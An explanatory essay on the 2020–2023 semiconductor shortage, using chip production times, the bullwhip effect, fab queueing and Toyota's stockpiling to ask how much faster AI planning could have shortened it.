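# The 2020–2023 semiconductor shortage as evidence on how fast supply chains can respond

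## The shortage in outline, and how a chip reaches a car

The semiconductor shortage of 2020–2023 was a worldwide lack of computer chips that began during the COVID-19 pandemic. It affected electronics of all kinds, but carmakers suffered some of the largest losses. They built millions fewer vehicles than planned, mostly because they could not get enough cheap chips made with older production processes. The shortage is perhaps the best-documented recent example of how fast industry can make more of a product, or redirect what it already makes, when demand suddenly rises. Factories already knew how to make the chips, and carmakers, chipmakers and governments all wanted the shortage to end. Even so, after car demand rebounded at the end of 2020, a lack of chips regularly halted assembly lines until about the middle of 2023.

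That delay bears on a dispute about artificial intelligence. Some people who expect much more capable AI argue that it could reorganise industry quickly, because it would design, plan and negotiate far faster than human staff can. Whether it would have shortened the chip shortage depends on how those two and a half years divide between decision time and physical time. People spent the decision time forecasting, negotiating, designing and planning. During the physical time, wafers moved through machines, chips were tested and shipped, and builders put up factories. Faster thinking acts directly on decision time and only indirectly on physical time.

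### From silicon wafer to finished car

The RH850/U2A8, a car chip from the Japanese company Renesas, is a microcontroller (MCU), a small computer on one chip. Each MCU in a car typically runs a single function, such as braking or a window motor. TechInsights' *TSMC 28 nm eFlash (Renesas RH850/U2A8) Process Flow Analysis* traces the RH850/U2A8's manufacture to TSMC in Taiwan, the largest foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs).

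The chip begins as a small patch on a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. Two firms, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, hold 60% of the market for wafers, according to the consultancy P3 (2024). Chipmaking also uses more than 400 chemicals. Some of these materials are single-source inputs, which only one or very few approved firms can supply.

The silicon wafer then enters a chip factory, or fab. Machines repeatedly lay down thin films, print patterns on them with light and strip away the unwanted material with chemicals or plasma, until copies of the same circuit cover the wafer. The RH850/U2A8 needs hundreds of steps, and complex wafers can need up to 1,400, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage* (2021). The association, which represents American chipmakers, puts the cycle time (from the first step in the fab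 to the last) at about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes.

Next a saw cuts the wafer into separate chips. Packaging plants enclose each chip, add its electrical connections and test it. Many chips sit on a package substrate, a small layered board that connects the chip to the circuit board beneath it. Packaging and testing are labor-intensive, which is why most of this work happens in Asia. The association estimates that it takes up to six weeks.

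So an ordinary chip takes around 18 weeks to make. The association's headline figure is 26 weeks, but that appears to add the six weeks of packaging and test to the slowest advanced process, which few car chips use. The association also had a reason to stress how long chips take, since it argues in the same text against governments deciding who should get them. Still, its figures are consistent with other estimates. The consultancy McKinsey estimates a product already established on a production line can take more than four months, and ECIA, an electronic components trade association, gives a range from 12 weeks to more than six months.

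The finished chip rarely goes straight to a carmaker. A tier-1 supplier, a firm that sells finished modules directly to carmakers, buys it, mounts it on a circuit board with other parts, tests the module and ships it to the assembly plant. C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said on the *Q2 2021 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2021) that it takes at least six months to get from chip production to car production, with several tiers of suppliers in between. It is unclear whether he was counting from the first step in the fab, which would leave about two months for the module and the car, or from the finished chip, which would make the whole journey nearer ten months.

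These times apply only to parts that are already approved. A new chip, or an old chip from a new factory, must first pass qualification, the tests and customer approvals required before it can go into a car. A carmaker can switch to a second source (another approved maker of the same or an interchangeable part) if it has one, and otherwise has to wait.

### Why cars use old chips, and why one can stop a vehicle

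Chipmakers label each generation of their process, or node, in nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer process with denser circuits. Fabs make most car chips on mature nodes, which are those of roughly 28 nanometres and larger. A chip that controls a window motor does not need the computing power of a phone chip. Many of the other chips in a car sense voltages or switch currents, and these gain little from smaller circuits. S&P Global Mobility, a firm that forecasts vehicle production, expects some analogue and power components to stay on mature nodes permanently. Heat, vibration and a long working life also favour proven parts, and any replacement would have to be qualified again.

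The choice suits engineers, but it left carmakers in a weak position as customers. TSMC makes about 70% of the world's car microcontrollers by P3's estimate, yet its car business brought in just 3% of its revenue in the last quarter of 2020, against 51% from smartphones, according to TSMC's *Q4 2020 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2021). About 80% of the $25–28 billion the company planned to invest in 2021 was for its advanced processes. Carmakers also had to share the older nodes with makers of radio chips for 5G networks and power chips for servers and PCs, according to McKinsey.

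A modern car contains roughly 1,400 chips, and Accenture's *Harnessing the power of the semiconductor value chain* observes that a threat to the supply of any one of them threatens the whole product. If each car needs *n* units of a given chip and the carmaker holds *S* of them, it has enough of that chip for *S/n* cars. The lowest such figure across all the chips limits how many cars it can finish. A plant with enough of one chip for 70,000 cars and enough of every other chip for 100,000 can complete only 70,000 until more of the scarce chip arrives. Ford at one point parked thousands of unfinished vehicles at a racetrack in Kentucky while it waited for chips.

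### From the spring of 2020 to the summer of 2023

The pandemic's first lockdowns cut car sales by as much as 80% in Europe, 70% in China and nearly 50% in the United States, according to McKinsey. Carmakers shut their plants and cut their chip orders. Meanwhile, people working from home were buying computers and network equipment, and chipmakers shifted production to the companies that made them. Wei told analysts the following January that TSMC's car-chip customers were still reducing their demand in the third quarter of 2020, and that demand recovered suddenly in the fourth. By then, many of TSMC's production lines had had little spare capacity all year.

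Assembly lines around the world began to stop in the first quarter of 2021. Fabs could do little at once because they were already nearly full. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Increasing Chip Production* (2022) puts utilisation, the share of capacity in use, above 95% from December 2020 onwards. Suppliers rationed scarce output among their customers, a practice called allocation. A winter storm in Texas in February and a fire at a Renesas plant in Japan in March then took working factories out of production.

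Yet the association reports that unit sales of chips designed for cars beat the record set in September 2018 in every month from September 2020 to November 2021. Supply grew through the worst of the shortage, but orders grew faster.

In July 2021 Wei expected the shortage to be "greatly reduced" for TSMC's customers from that quarter on, because the foundry had raised its microcontroller output by about 30% in the first half of the year. But more vehicles were lost that quarter than in any other, partly because lockdowns closed factories in Malaysia, a centre of chip packaging, so not all the extra wafers could become chips. Wei's forecast also covered only TSMC's customers. And by his figure of six months from chip to car, much of the output TSMC added in the spring could hardly have reached an assembly line before the autumn.

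The shortage persisted into 2022. Drawing on information from the industry, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2022) named wafer production capacity as the main bottleneck and said it would need a longer-term solution. The shortage began to ease in the second half of that year, and much of the relief came from weaker demand for phones and PCs. Christopher Rolland, an analyst at the trading firm Susquehanna International Group, told fDi Intelligence that waiting times had shortened because of lower demand and, to a lesser extent, more supply. He added that the factories companies had announced since 2021 had so far made little difference, since much of their capacity would open in 2023 or later. The episode is therefore harder to use as a measure of how fast supply can grow, because falling demand for other electronics freed capacity and helped end the shortage.

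In July 2023 S&P Global Mobility judged the shortage mostly over for carmakers. It estimated that chip supply could support 22 million vehicles a quarter, or 88 million a year, still below the 94.1 million the industry built in 2018. Several types of chip remained scarce.

### How long buyers waited

Lead time is the time from a customer's order to delivery, including any wait in the queue. The press most often quoted figures from Rolland's team at Susquehanna, which has tracked the average lead time across all kinds of chip since 2017. The trade news site SemiMedia reported the team's figures for the end of 2021 (SemiMedia, January 2022) and the end of 2022 (SemiMedia, 2023).

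| Month | Average lead time, all chips | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 13.6 weeks | fDi Intelligence |
| December 2021 | 25.8 weeks | SemiMedia |
| May 2022 (peak) | 27.1 weeks | fDi Intelligence |
| October 2022 | 25.5 weeks | fDi Intelligence |
| December 2022 | about 24 weeks | SemiMedia |

(fDi Intelligence gives its numbers in days; Bloomberg's *Chip Delivery Times Fall by a Day as Companies See Some Relief* gives the same peak in weeks.) Figures from before the end of 2021 need care. Bloomberg's *Chip Crisis in 'Danger Zone' as Wait Times Reach New Record* (May 2021) reported 17 weeks for April, the longest wait on record at that time, but Susquehanna later added data sources and revised its earlier estimates, so that number is not comparable with the later ones.

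The starting lead time of 13.6 weeks was shorter than the roughly 18 weeks it takes to make an ordinary chip, which was possible only because sellers kept finished or half-finished chips in stock. By the peak, that stock had run out and orders were queuing. Since production took about 18 of the 27 weeks, roughly nine were spent in the queue.

In February 2022 the average wait for a microcontroller was 35.7 weeks, compared with 26.2 weeks for all chips (SemiMedia, March 2022), so perhaps half of the microcontroller wait was time spent in the queue. Phil Amsrud, an analyst at S&P Global Mobility, describes a longer delay in 2021 and 2022, of a year or more from order to shipment, up from three to four months before the pandemic.

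The level also depends on the data source. Bain & Company's *The Chip Shortage Recovery Has Turned a Corner* uses LevaData's figures and shows lead times peaking at about 36 weeks in January 2022, four months before Susquehanna's peak. Both series were still far above normal at the start of 2023, though published lead times may have lagged behind actual ones. Distributors were reluctant to quote shorter times for fear that customers would cancel their orders, according to SemiMedia's *Chip lead times continue to shorten* (2023).

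TechInsights' *Tracker* puts the average lead time for car chips at 14.9 weeks in the last quarter of 2023 and 14.3 in the first quarter of 2024, with most types back at their pre-pandemic level. Processors and controllers recovered more slowly, and TechInsights' *Automotive Semiconductor Lead Times* still puts them at almost 22 weeks at the end of 2023.

### Counting the lost vehicles

S&P Global Mobility estimates that the chip shortage reduced light-vehicle production by more than 9.5 million in 2021, including 3.5 million in the third quarter. Another 3 million vehicles were lost in 2022 and about 524,000 in the first half of 2023, for a total of about 13 million. The 2021 loss equals about a tenth of the industry's 2018 output.

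S&P's analysts reached these numbers by comparing carmakers' announced production cuts with the firm's own estimate of what the carmakers had planned to build in the same period. The count therefore depends on what companies chose to announce, and on plans that outsiders can only estimate. It also misses some losses towards the end, because once carmakers schedule fewer cars in expectation of fewer chips, the cars they never scheduled are not counted as lost. Mark Fulthorpe, who runs S&P's production forecasts, conceded something close to this in 2023 when he said that constraint remained but was "impossible to identify". The fall to 524,000 must reflect some adaptation of this kind as well as real relief.

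The other widely cited figure is $210 billion of lost revenue for 2021. It comes from the consultancy AlixPartners, whose *Shortages related to semiconductors to cost the auto industry $210 billion* (2021) also forecast a loss of 7.7 million vehicles. AlixPartners published the forecast in September 2021, with more than three months of the year left, whereas S&P's 9.5 million is a retrospective estimate from 2023. The revenue forecast had already risen from $60.6 billion in January, according to International Business Times, to $110 billion in May. AlixPartners also warned that carmakers were short of resin, steel and workers at the same time, and when a car lacks two things, an analyst has to decide which shortage to blame for the loss.

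The forecast loss of $210 billion in revenue on 7.7 million vehicles works out at about $27,000 per vehicle. S&P estimates that the average car of 2020 contained about $500 worth of chips, so all the chips in those 7.7 million cars would have cost under $4 billion. On those numbers, carmakers could have paid many times the usual price for the few parts they lacked and still come out ahead. But S&P also describes carmakers raising prices, cutting discounts and putting the chips they had into their most profitable models, with some earning more on fewer cars. Those firms had less reason to pay heavily to end the shortage than the $210 billion forecast suggests.

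## Cancelled orders, double orders and what buyers could not see

Worldwide car sales fell 14% in 2020, according to TSMC's annual report for that year. TSMC expected growth "in the low-teens" for 2021, which would have left sales slightly below their 2019 level. New cars tend to carry more chips than older ones, so chip demand could recover faster than car sales, but a fall and recovery of that size does not by itself explain more than two years of shortage. Much of the shortage came from how and when carmakers ordered chips.

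Many carmakers and tier-1 suppliers buy "just in time", ordering parts close to the date of production and keeping little stock. They cut their chip orders in the spring of 2020 and, with so little stock, were short of chips when car buyers came back. Firms in other industries had meanwhile secured some of the capacity that carmakers gave up, according to McKinsey's *Semiconductor shortage* (Burkacky, Deichmann and colleagues, 2022). TSMC's revenue shifted in the same direction, with revenue from car chips falling 23% in a single quarter while revenue from smartphone chips rose 12% and from high-performance computing 25% (*Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited Q3 FY2020 Earnings Call*).

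Wei estimated that it takes six months to get from chip to car, so the chips that carmakers did not order in the third quarter of 2020 would have been the ones their assembly lines needed in the first quarter of 2021. New orders in the fourth quarter came too late to replace them. Carmakers could not quickly fill the gap afterwards either, because phone and computer firms had taken the production lines. TSMC also expected its customers to protect themselves by holding more stock than usual, and for longer, so carmakers were queuing behind firms that were buying chips to store as well as to use.

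### How swings in orders grow from buyer to supplier

A supplier's orders usually vary more than its customers' sales, and the variation grows with each step away from the final buyer. This is the bullwhip effect. Chen, Drezner and colleagues, in *The Bullwhip Effect*, trace the name to Procter & Gamble executives, who noticed that parents bought Pampers at a fairly steady rate while retailers' orders to wholesalers fluctuated, and wholesalers' orders to the company varied even more.

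The effect can occur without panic or bad judgement. Suppose a buyer checks its stock once a week and orders enough to bring the total on hand and on order up to a target. The target is *L* times the weekly sales forecast, where *L* is the lead time in weeks plus one (for the week between checks) and the forecast is average sales over the last *p* weeks. When a busy week raises that average, the buyer replaces what it sold and also orders extra to reach the higher target. Its order therefore equals (1 + *L*/*p*) times the latest week's sales, minus *L*/*p* times sales in the week that just dropped out of the average.

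If sales in different weeks are independent of each other, the variance of the orders (a standard measure of how widely they swing) exceeds the variance of the sales by this ratio:

Var(orders) / Var(sales) = 1 + 2*L*/*p* + 2*L*²/*p*²

The formula comes from Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*. It is exact when the buyer keeps no safety margin, and with a margin the ratio is at least this large. Because *L* is squared, long lead times have a large effect on the ratio.

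Take a buyer that sells 100 units a week, forecasts from the last ten weeks, and has one week in which it sells 110.

| Lead time | Next order after the week of 110 | Order ten weeks later, when that week leaves the average | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 113 | 97 | 1.78 |
| 4 weeks | 115 | 95 | 2.50 |
| 12 weeks | 123 | 87 | 6.98 |
| 26 weeks | 137 | 73 | 20.98 |

At a lead time of 26 weeks, close to the average wait for chips at the end of 2021, ten extra sales raise orders by 37 units, and orders then fall to 27 below normal. Arief (2026), in *deepbullwhip*, checked the formula against 2,000 simulated demand histories, and his results for the first three lead times match the table to within 0.14%.

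A buyer can make its orders less volatile by averaging demand over a longer period. With a 12-week lead time and a 52-week average, the ratio falls to about 1.6. But a carmaker that forecast this way in late 2020 would have been slow to notice that its customers had returned.

Each supplier then applies a similar rule to orders that already fluctuate, so the ratios multiply along the chain. Arief simulated four stages (a distributor or carmaker, a packaging plant, a foundry and a wafer maker) with lead times of 2, 4, 12 and 8 weeks. In one run the wafer maker's orders had 838 times the variance of final sales, and shortening the foundry's lead time from 12 weeks to 8 cut that to about 90 times. The sizes of these numbers are unreliable, because Arief's results on invented demand and on actual chip sales differed by a factor of 155 under the same ordering rule. His simulated suppliers also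 always deliver on time, which chipmakers could not do in 2021.

When suppliers fall behind, lead times grow and become harder to predict, and both changes make orders larger. The average lead time grew by 13.5 weeks between May 2020 and its peak two years later, so a buyer using a steady 100 chips a week would have needed about 1,350 more on order at the peak than at the start. To its supplier, those extra orders would have looked like new demand.

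Michna, Disney and Nielsen (2017), in *The impact of stochastic lead times on the bullwhip effect*, worked out the second effect for a buyer who has to forecast the lead time as well as sales. If sales average 100 a week with a standard deviation of 10, the lead time has a standard deviation of two weeks, and the buyer forecasts the next lead time by averaging the last ten, their formula adds about 8 to the variance ratio, more than the whole ratio for a steady 12-week wait. They assumed that lead times vary at random around a fixed average, but in 2021 lead times climbed for months, so the example shows only how sensitive orders are to uncertainty about delivery.

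### Ordering more than anyone needed

Shortages also give buyers a reason to exaggerate their orders. If a supplier rations its output in proportion to order size, a customer that needs 100 chips and expects to receive half of what it orders should order 200. Chen and colleagues list this as one of five causes of the bullwhip effect, along with forecasting, lead times, batch ordering and price changes. Inflated orders mislead the supplier about demand and penalise customers who report their needs honestly.

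Burkacky and colleagues estimated in June 2022 that the car industry was ordering 10 to 20% more chips than it needed. They also expected carmakers and tier-1 suppliers to order enough chips that year for about 120 million new cars, against forecast sales of about 83 million, which implies a much larger excess of about 45%. Some of the gap may be stock-building, which they count separately from over-ordering. Some may also come from the sales forecast, since a forecast made during a shortage probably left out cars that carmakers would be unable to build. So it would be wrong to treat the chips for all 37 million extra cars as phantom orders.

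Over-ordering could change who received a full fab's wafers, but not how many it made. It also made investment decisions harder, because a chipmaker considering whether to expand an old, low-margin production line had to guess how many of its orders would remain after the shortage. That worry was reasonable, as Arief describes a glut after the rush, with double-digit price falls for memory chips by 2023.

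### What the Commerce Department learned

The U.S. Commerce Department tried to get a clearer picture by asking companies directly. It sent out a voluntary request for information in September 2021, set a deadline in November and published the results in January 2022. More than 150 organisations replied, including nearly every major chipmaker and buyers from several industries.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* puts the median buyer's stock of chips at 40 days in 2019 and fewer than five in 2021. Running down stocks gave that buyer about 35 days of extra supply, which it could use only once, and left it less protected against disruptions. A COVID-19 outbreak or power cut that closes an overseas plant for two or three weeks can stop a factory with five days of chips, but is only an inconvenience to one with 40.

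Median demand was as much as 17% higher in 2021 than in 2019, and buyers said their supply had not kept pace. The scarcest products were of three types:

| Type of chip | Examples of the scarce nodes |
|---|---|
| Microcontrollers | 40, 90, 150, 180 and 250 nm |
| Analogue chips (power management, image sensors, radio) | 40, 130, 160, 180 and 800 nm |
| Optoelectronic chips (sensors and switches) | 65, 110 and 180 nm |

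All of these are mature nodes, and cars use all three types.

The reported fall in stock and 17% rise in demand cover only the chips that buyers singled out, and the stock figure covers only those they found hardest to get. The department's press release, *Commerce Semiconductor Data Confirms Urgent Need*, omits this limit and presents 17% as the rise in demand for semiconductors generally. The department was asking Congress for $52 billion for chip manufacturing at the time. Buyers who were over-ordering in 2021 may also have reported their orders as their demand, in which case the 17% includes some of the exaggeration the survey was meant to avoid.

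Whatever the exact numbers, the replies support the conclusion that producers often lacked a clear view of demand and buyers often did not know where their chips came from.

### Why carmakers could not see past their direct suppliers

A carmaker that buys a braking module knows the tier-1 supplier that sells it, but has no contract with the foundry that made the microcontroller inside or the plant that packaged it. In Harvard Magazine's *How AI Is Reshaping Supply Chains*, Mark Fagan, who lectures on public policy at Harvard, says companies know their direct suppliers but not the remote ones where a failure may begin, much as people know their close relatives but few can name their third cousins.

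Electronics manufacturers share supply and demand information along the whole chain, so carmakers could in principle have done the same. Burkacky and colleagues think carmakers never had to, because their industry was growing steadily and had enough market power to leave the problem to its suppliers. Practical obstacles had also built up. Companies lacked a common set of names for chip families and nodes. Carmakers planned in numbers of vehicles, while chipmakers needed to know the exact components. Customers could choose from many options, and carmakers often changed their plans after their suppliers had started production, so even a carmaker that forecast its total sales well could misjudge how many of a particular chip it needed.

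As a result, warnings travelled slowly. Harman, a maker of car audio and display systems, was running short of processors and power-management chips as early as November 2020, before carmakers' assembly lines began to stop, according to Shirouzu's Reuters report *How Toyota thrives when the chips are down*.

### Toyota's stockpile

Toyota, the company most associated with just-in-time production, had already decided to make chips an exception. The earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 cut off many of its suppliers, and production outside Japan took six months to return to normal. Toyota then listed 500 priority items that needed a secure supply, including chips from Renesas, and began requiring suppliers to hold two to six months' worth of chips, depending on delivery times. Four unnamed sources told Shirouzu that Toyota pays for this by returning part of the price cuts it demands from suppliers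 each year.

Toyota also knew more about what it was buying. It ran its own chip plant for three decades from 1989, and it avoided "black boxes", parts whose technology only the supplier understands. After 2011 it built Rescue, a database that maps its suppliers and their suppliers. According to Fortune (2021), Toyota's former purchasing chief said Rescue had cut the time to find the source of a problem from two weeks to 12 hours.

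In February 2021, while Volkswagen, General Motors, Ford and others were slowing or stopping production, Toyota's finance chief said that it had "one to four months of stocks as necessary" for various components and expected no disruption from chips (Asharq Al-Awsat). In May it was still beating its sales targets (Japan Today, *Lessons from 2011 disaster help Toyota ride out chip shortage*). On 19 August Toyota cut its planned September output by 360,000 vehicles, or about 40%, and announced that it would suspend 27 production lines in Japan (The Japan Times, 2021). In September it cut another 70,000 vehicles from that month and 330,000 from October, and lowered its production forecast for the year by 300,000 (Autocar Professional, *Toyota cuts FY2022 production forecast by 300,000 units*), about 3% of the 9.3 million it had planned.

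So Toyota held out for roughly half a year longer than its rivals, and perhaps a little more. A stock meant to last *S* months can last much longer, because suppliers seldom stop delivering altogether. If they deliver a fraction *f* of what a carmaker uses, it lasts *S*/(1 − *f*) months. Four months of stock lasts eight months if deliveries cover half of use, and 20 months if they cover 80%.

Toyota's chips may not have run out in August. The company blamed its production cut on both the chip shortage and the spread of COVID-19 in Southeast Asia, where it buys many other parts. A spokesperson said the outbreaks were the bigger problem for Toyota at that point, according to IndustryWeek's *Toyota Announces 40% Worldwide Production Cut Due Next Month* (2021). The cut shows the limit of stockpiling only selected parts, but not how long the chips would have lasted.

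Other carmakers could not have copied Toyota once the shortage had begun. Toyota built its stock over several years when chipmakers had spare capacity. If every carmaker had tried to stockpile four months of microcontrollers in early 2021, they would have added four months of demand to a queue that was already too long.

### What better information could have changed

Better information would have helped most in the summer and autumn of 2020. A carmaker that knew its tier-1 suppliers' stocks, and knew that phone and computer firms were taking the production lines it had given up, would have had a good reason to keep some orders in place. By November, when Harman was already short of chips, the information would have helped less, because a chip ordered then could hardly have reached a car in the first quarter of 2021, even if a fab had started on it immediately.

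Shared information could also have directed chips to where they were worth most during 2021 and reduced duplicate orders, but it would not have eliminated the swings. Chen and colleagues found that giving every stage of a chain the final customers' demand figures reduces the bullwhip effect but does not eliminate it, because each stage still has to forecast over its lead time. Shared information also could not have increased wafer output when most fabs were already nearly full. And in April 2020, even a complete supplier database could not have shown how strong the rebound would be, because customers had not yet decided to buy the cars.

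Companies also might not tell the truth about their needs. A buyer that expects rationing gains by overstating them, and faster software would let it do so faster. Burkacky and colleagues propose binding orders as part of the remedy. For example, a carmaker might commit to a particular chip technology 18 months ahead and keep the right to switch until six months before shipment. A supplier can plan around such a commitment because breaking it costs the buyer money. Negotiating these terms counts as decision time, but much of the delay comes from persuading someone to accept the risk.

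Toyota's Rescue system saves about 13 days each time a problem arises, while making a replacement chip takes more than four months. A company with stock in reserve can use those 13 days to find another source before it runs out. The saving would have mattered much less to a buyer with five days of chips.

Recent AI tools aim to do this kind of monitoring automatically and on a much larger scale. Researchers at the chipmaker Infineon and the Technical University of Munich describe one in *A Systematic Approach to Constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Salkić, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026). They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, to search the public documents of five companies in the chip supply chain, including Intel and the wafer maker Siltronic. The model picked out statements describing risks or opportunities, merged duplicates and ranked the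 results, leaving 76,207 items.

To check them, the researchers gave a sample of 500 to a language model from another company, Anthropic. It judged 76.0% fully valid. The paper's headline figure of 92.6% also counts items that were only partly right. None was invented, and all the invalid ones came from documents that discussed a different company.

The rankings were less reliable. An industry expert ranked ten risks for each company, and the researchers calculated the correlation between the expert's order and the software's, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The average for risks was 0.55, but it ranged from 0.97 for Infineon to 0.24 for Siltronic. These figures are rough because there was only one expert per company and ten items per list. The expert also chose the ten from the software's top 100, so the test could not reveal a serious risk that the software had missed.

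Nobody measured recall, the share of real risks that the system finds. Recall is arguably the most important measure for early warning, because a missed warning can stop a car plant, while a false alarm takes up an analyst's afternoon. Fagan argues that AI can scan thousands of past failures for signs of the next one, but the accuracy figure in his example, over 95%, is for predicting which hospital patients will miss their appointments. Better predictions also don't guarantee better stock decisions. Arief cites research in which machine learning made forecasts 20% more accurate, yet inventory costs stayed the same or rose when running out was much more expensive than holding stock, as it is with car chips.

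Newer models would probably read the documents more accurately than GPT-4o did, but the documents would still be annual reports, investor presentations and the like. When a carmaker cancelled its microcontroller orders in the summer of 2020, such documents would have shown it months later, if at all. Order books and stock records would have shown it sooner, but they were private. The U.S. government had to ask companies for even a partial view of them, and did so about a year after the shortage began.

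## Getting more chips out of factories already running

When car orders came back in late 2020, the quickest way to make more chips was to push more wafers through existing fabs. A chip takes at least four months to make when the chipmaker has free capacity, and Burkacky and colleagues put the minimum at 18 months if it has to expand first. Most chipmakers had little free capacity, but they could run their fabs a little fuller, move urgent wafers to the front of the queue, or give car chips some of the capacity that other customers were using.

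### Why a wafer takes months

Wafers move through a fab in batches called lots. *Capacity Planning for Cluster Tools in the Semiconductor Industry* (2016) describes how each lot returns to the same machines many times as the fab builds up the chip's layers. Lots that have just started therefore compete for machines with lots that are nearly finished, and one overloaded group of machines can delay the same lot repeatedly.

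Researchers often test scheduling methods on SMT2020, a set of simulated fabs. Each product needs at least 500 steps, and more than 1,000 machines in 106 groups work on roughly 2,700 to 3,600 lots at once (Tassel, Kovács and colleagues, 2023, *Semiconductor Fab Scheduling with Self-Supervised and Reinforcement Learning*).

A lot spends most of its time in the fab waiting or otherwise idle. *Dynamic Multi-Criteria Bottleneck Severity Index (DMBSI) for Semiconductor Wafer Manufacturing* (2026) analyzes the records of one fab, where machines were processing a lot for only 20.2% of its cycle time. Lots sat in queues and racks for 28.8% of the time, and the remaining 51% was other unproductive time. Seven steps accounted for about 55% of the total time across all lots. The average lot took about 562 hours, a little over three weeks, so these shares may not hold in a fab with the more typical cycle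 time of 12 weeks. If they did, machines would process a wafer for about two and a half of those 12 weeks.

### Why queues lengthen as a fab fills up

In 1961 the British mathematician John Kingman published an approximation for the average wait at a busy machine:

Average wait ≈ *u*/(1 − *u*) × (*C*ₐ² + *C*ₛ²)/2 × *T*

Here *u* is the machine's utilisation and *T* is the average time it takes to process a lot. *C*ₐ and *C*ₛ measure how much the times between arrivals and the processing times vary, each as a standard deviation divided by the average. If lots arrived at even intervals and all took equally long to process, both would be zero and no lot would wait. In a real fab, breakdowns, maintenance and changes of machine settings keep them well above zero.

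Suppose a machine takes an hour per lot and both measures equal 1, so the middle term is also 1. The table's last column applies a common extension of the formula to ten identical machines that share one queue.

| Utilisation | Lots per machine per week | Average wait, one machine | Average wait, ten machines sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 134 | 4 hours | about 13 minutes |
| 90% | 151 | 9 hours | about 41 minutes |
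| 95% | 160 | 19 hours | about 1 hour 40 minutes |

Raising utilization from 90% to 95% adds less than 6% to output and more than doubles the wait. Waits are much shorter when machines share a queue, because a lot can go to whichever machine comes free first, but they still rise steeply with utilization. Machine groups in SMT2020 average about a dozen machines, so the last column is closer to a real fab. Its waits are also in line with the fab records above, where lots queued about 1.4 hours for every hour of processing.

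Fabs had run above 90% utilisation since the second quarter of 2020, according to the US Department of Commerce, so chipmakers had used most of their spare capacity before carmakers needed it. A fab at 90% can raise its output by at most 11%, and getting close to that would mean very long queues of wafers waiting to be processed. Starting more wafers also lengthens the queues before any extra chips come out.

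Long queues also make delivery dates harder to predict. *Modelling and Control of Production Systems based on Observed Inter-event Times* (2022), a doctoral thesis using records from Bosch's fab in Reutlingen, Germany, describes total cycle times there as highly uncertain. Buyers order more when delivery is uncertain, as the bullwhip formulas imply.

### What better scheduling could add

Waiting is the part of physical time that better planning could most plausibly shorten. In Kingman's formula, halving the irregularity term halves the wait. A fab could instead keep the wait the same and produce more. In the one-machine example, halving the irregularity would let the machine run at 94.7% of capacity instead of 90% with the same nine-hour wait, producing about 5% more.

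Most fabs already use software rules that choose a machine's next lot within seconds. The standard rule in SMT2020 first serves lots that must start their next step within a time limit, then urgent lots, then lots that need no change of machine settings, and breaks ties by order of arrival or by due date. Such rules use little information from beyond the machine itself, so a system that took account of the whole fab might choose better.

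Tassel and colleagues, some of whom work at the chipmaker Infineon, trained a neural network to rank the waiting lots. They found that it gave shorter cycle times and fewer late orders than the usual rules in both of SMT2020's simulated fabs. *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (Yeganeh, Shekari and colleagues, 2026) describes a project with STMicroelectronics, a large supplier of car chips. The team used simulations of real industrial scenarios to train a single program to choose the next lot for every machine in the fab, and reports consistent gains in throughput and utilisation.

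Both results come from simulations, and real fabs are more varied than SMT2020. *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs* (2025) uses an industrial dataset with a similar number of machines but more than ten times as many products. It also notes that SMT2020 treats all the machines in a group as identical, which makes the problem much simpler. Even perfect scheduling cannot run the machines that limit a fab's output above 100% of their capacity. In 2021, perfect scheduling might have added a few per cent to output, which would have helped carmakers only if they had received the extra wafers.

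### Priority lots

A fab can move urgent lots to the front of the queue at every step. Engineers call these hot lots, and the most urgent ones super hot lots. In Tassel and colleagues' simulations, one type of hot lot took roughly 1.4 times its theoretical minimum time to get through the fab.

The single machine at 95% utilisation shows why a fab can run only a few hot lots. Without priorities, every lot waits 19 hours on average. If hot lots take up five percentage points of the machine's time, they wait about one hour, mostly for the machine to finish its current lot, and ordinary lots wait 20 hours. But if half of all lots are hot, the ordinary ones wait about 36 hours. If every lot is hot, they all wait 19 hours again, because priority moves waiting time from some customers to others without reducing the total.

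In practice, urgent lots also increase the total waiting time. They take priority even when a machine must stop to change its settings and then change them back. If these extra changes took another 2% of the machine's time, its utilisation would rise to 97% and the average wait would rise from 19 hours to 32. Some machines process several lots together, and running such a machine for a single urgent lot wastes the rest of its capacity.

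TSMC used this tool in early 2021. SemiMedia's *TSMC's production capacity in 2Q21 will be dominated by automotive and 5G* (2021) described reports that the company had a "super hot runs" plan and said that car-chip suppliers would probably get more capacity in the second quarter. Priority treatment could save weeks at most. If queues make up 28.8% of a 12-week cycle, a lot that never queued would still spend about eight and a half weeks in the fab, followed by packaging, testing and the remaining steps before the chips reached a car.

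### Taking capacity from other customers

With fabs nearly full, foundries could make many more car chips only by using suitable lines that were making other products. An advanced line for phone processors cannot simply switch to microcontrollers, which use older processes and often need memory built into the chip. Carmakers also require approved production sites, so moving their chips to a different fab required a separate round of tests. Even on a suitable line, perfecting production of a chip takes about 24 weeks, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association, so the fastest gains came from making more of the chips a line already produced.

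Taiwan News reported in April 2021 that TSMC had said in January it would give car chips priority, after carmakers and several governments asked for help. It then worked with its other customers to adjust their delivery schedules. Germany was among the governments that approached Taiwan. Taiwanese officials asked for help obtaining COVID-19 vaccines in return, but the request does not seem to have succeeded, according to Fortune (2021).

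On 21 May 2021, a day after a second round of meetings between the U.S. Commerce Department and the industry, TSMC announced that it would make 60% more microcontrollers that year than in 2020. Taipei Times (2021) quotes the company as saying that it had taken capacity from customers in other industries that were also facing high demand. Reuters (2021) reported the increase as if it had already happened, but in July TSMC still only expected an increase of "close to 60%".

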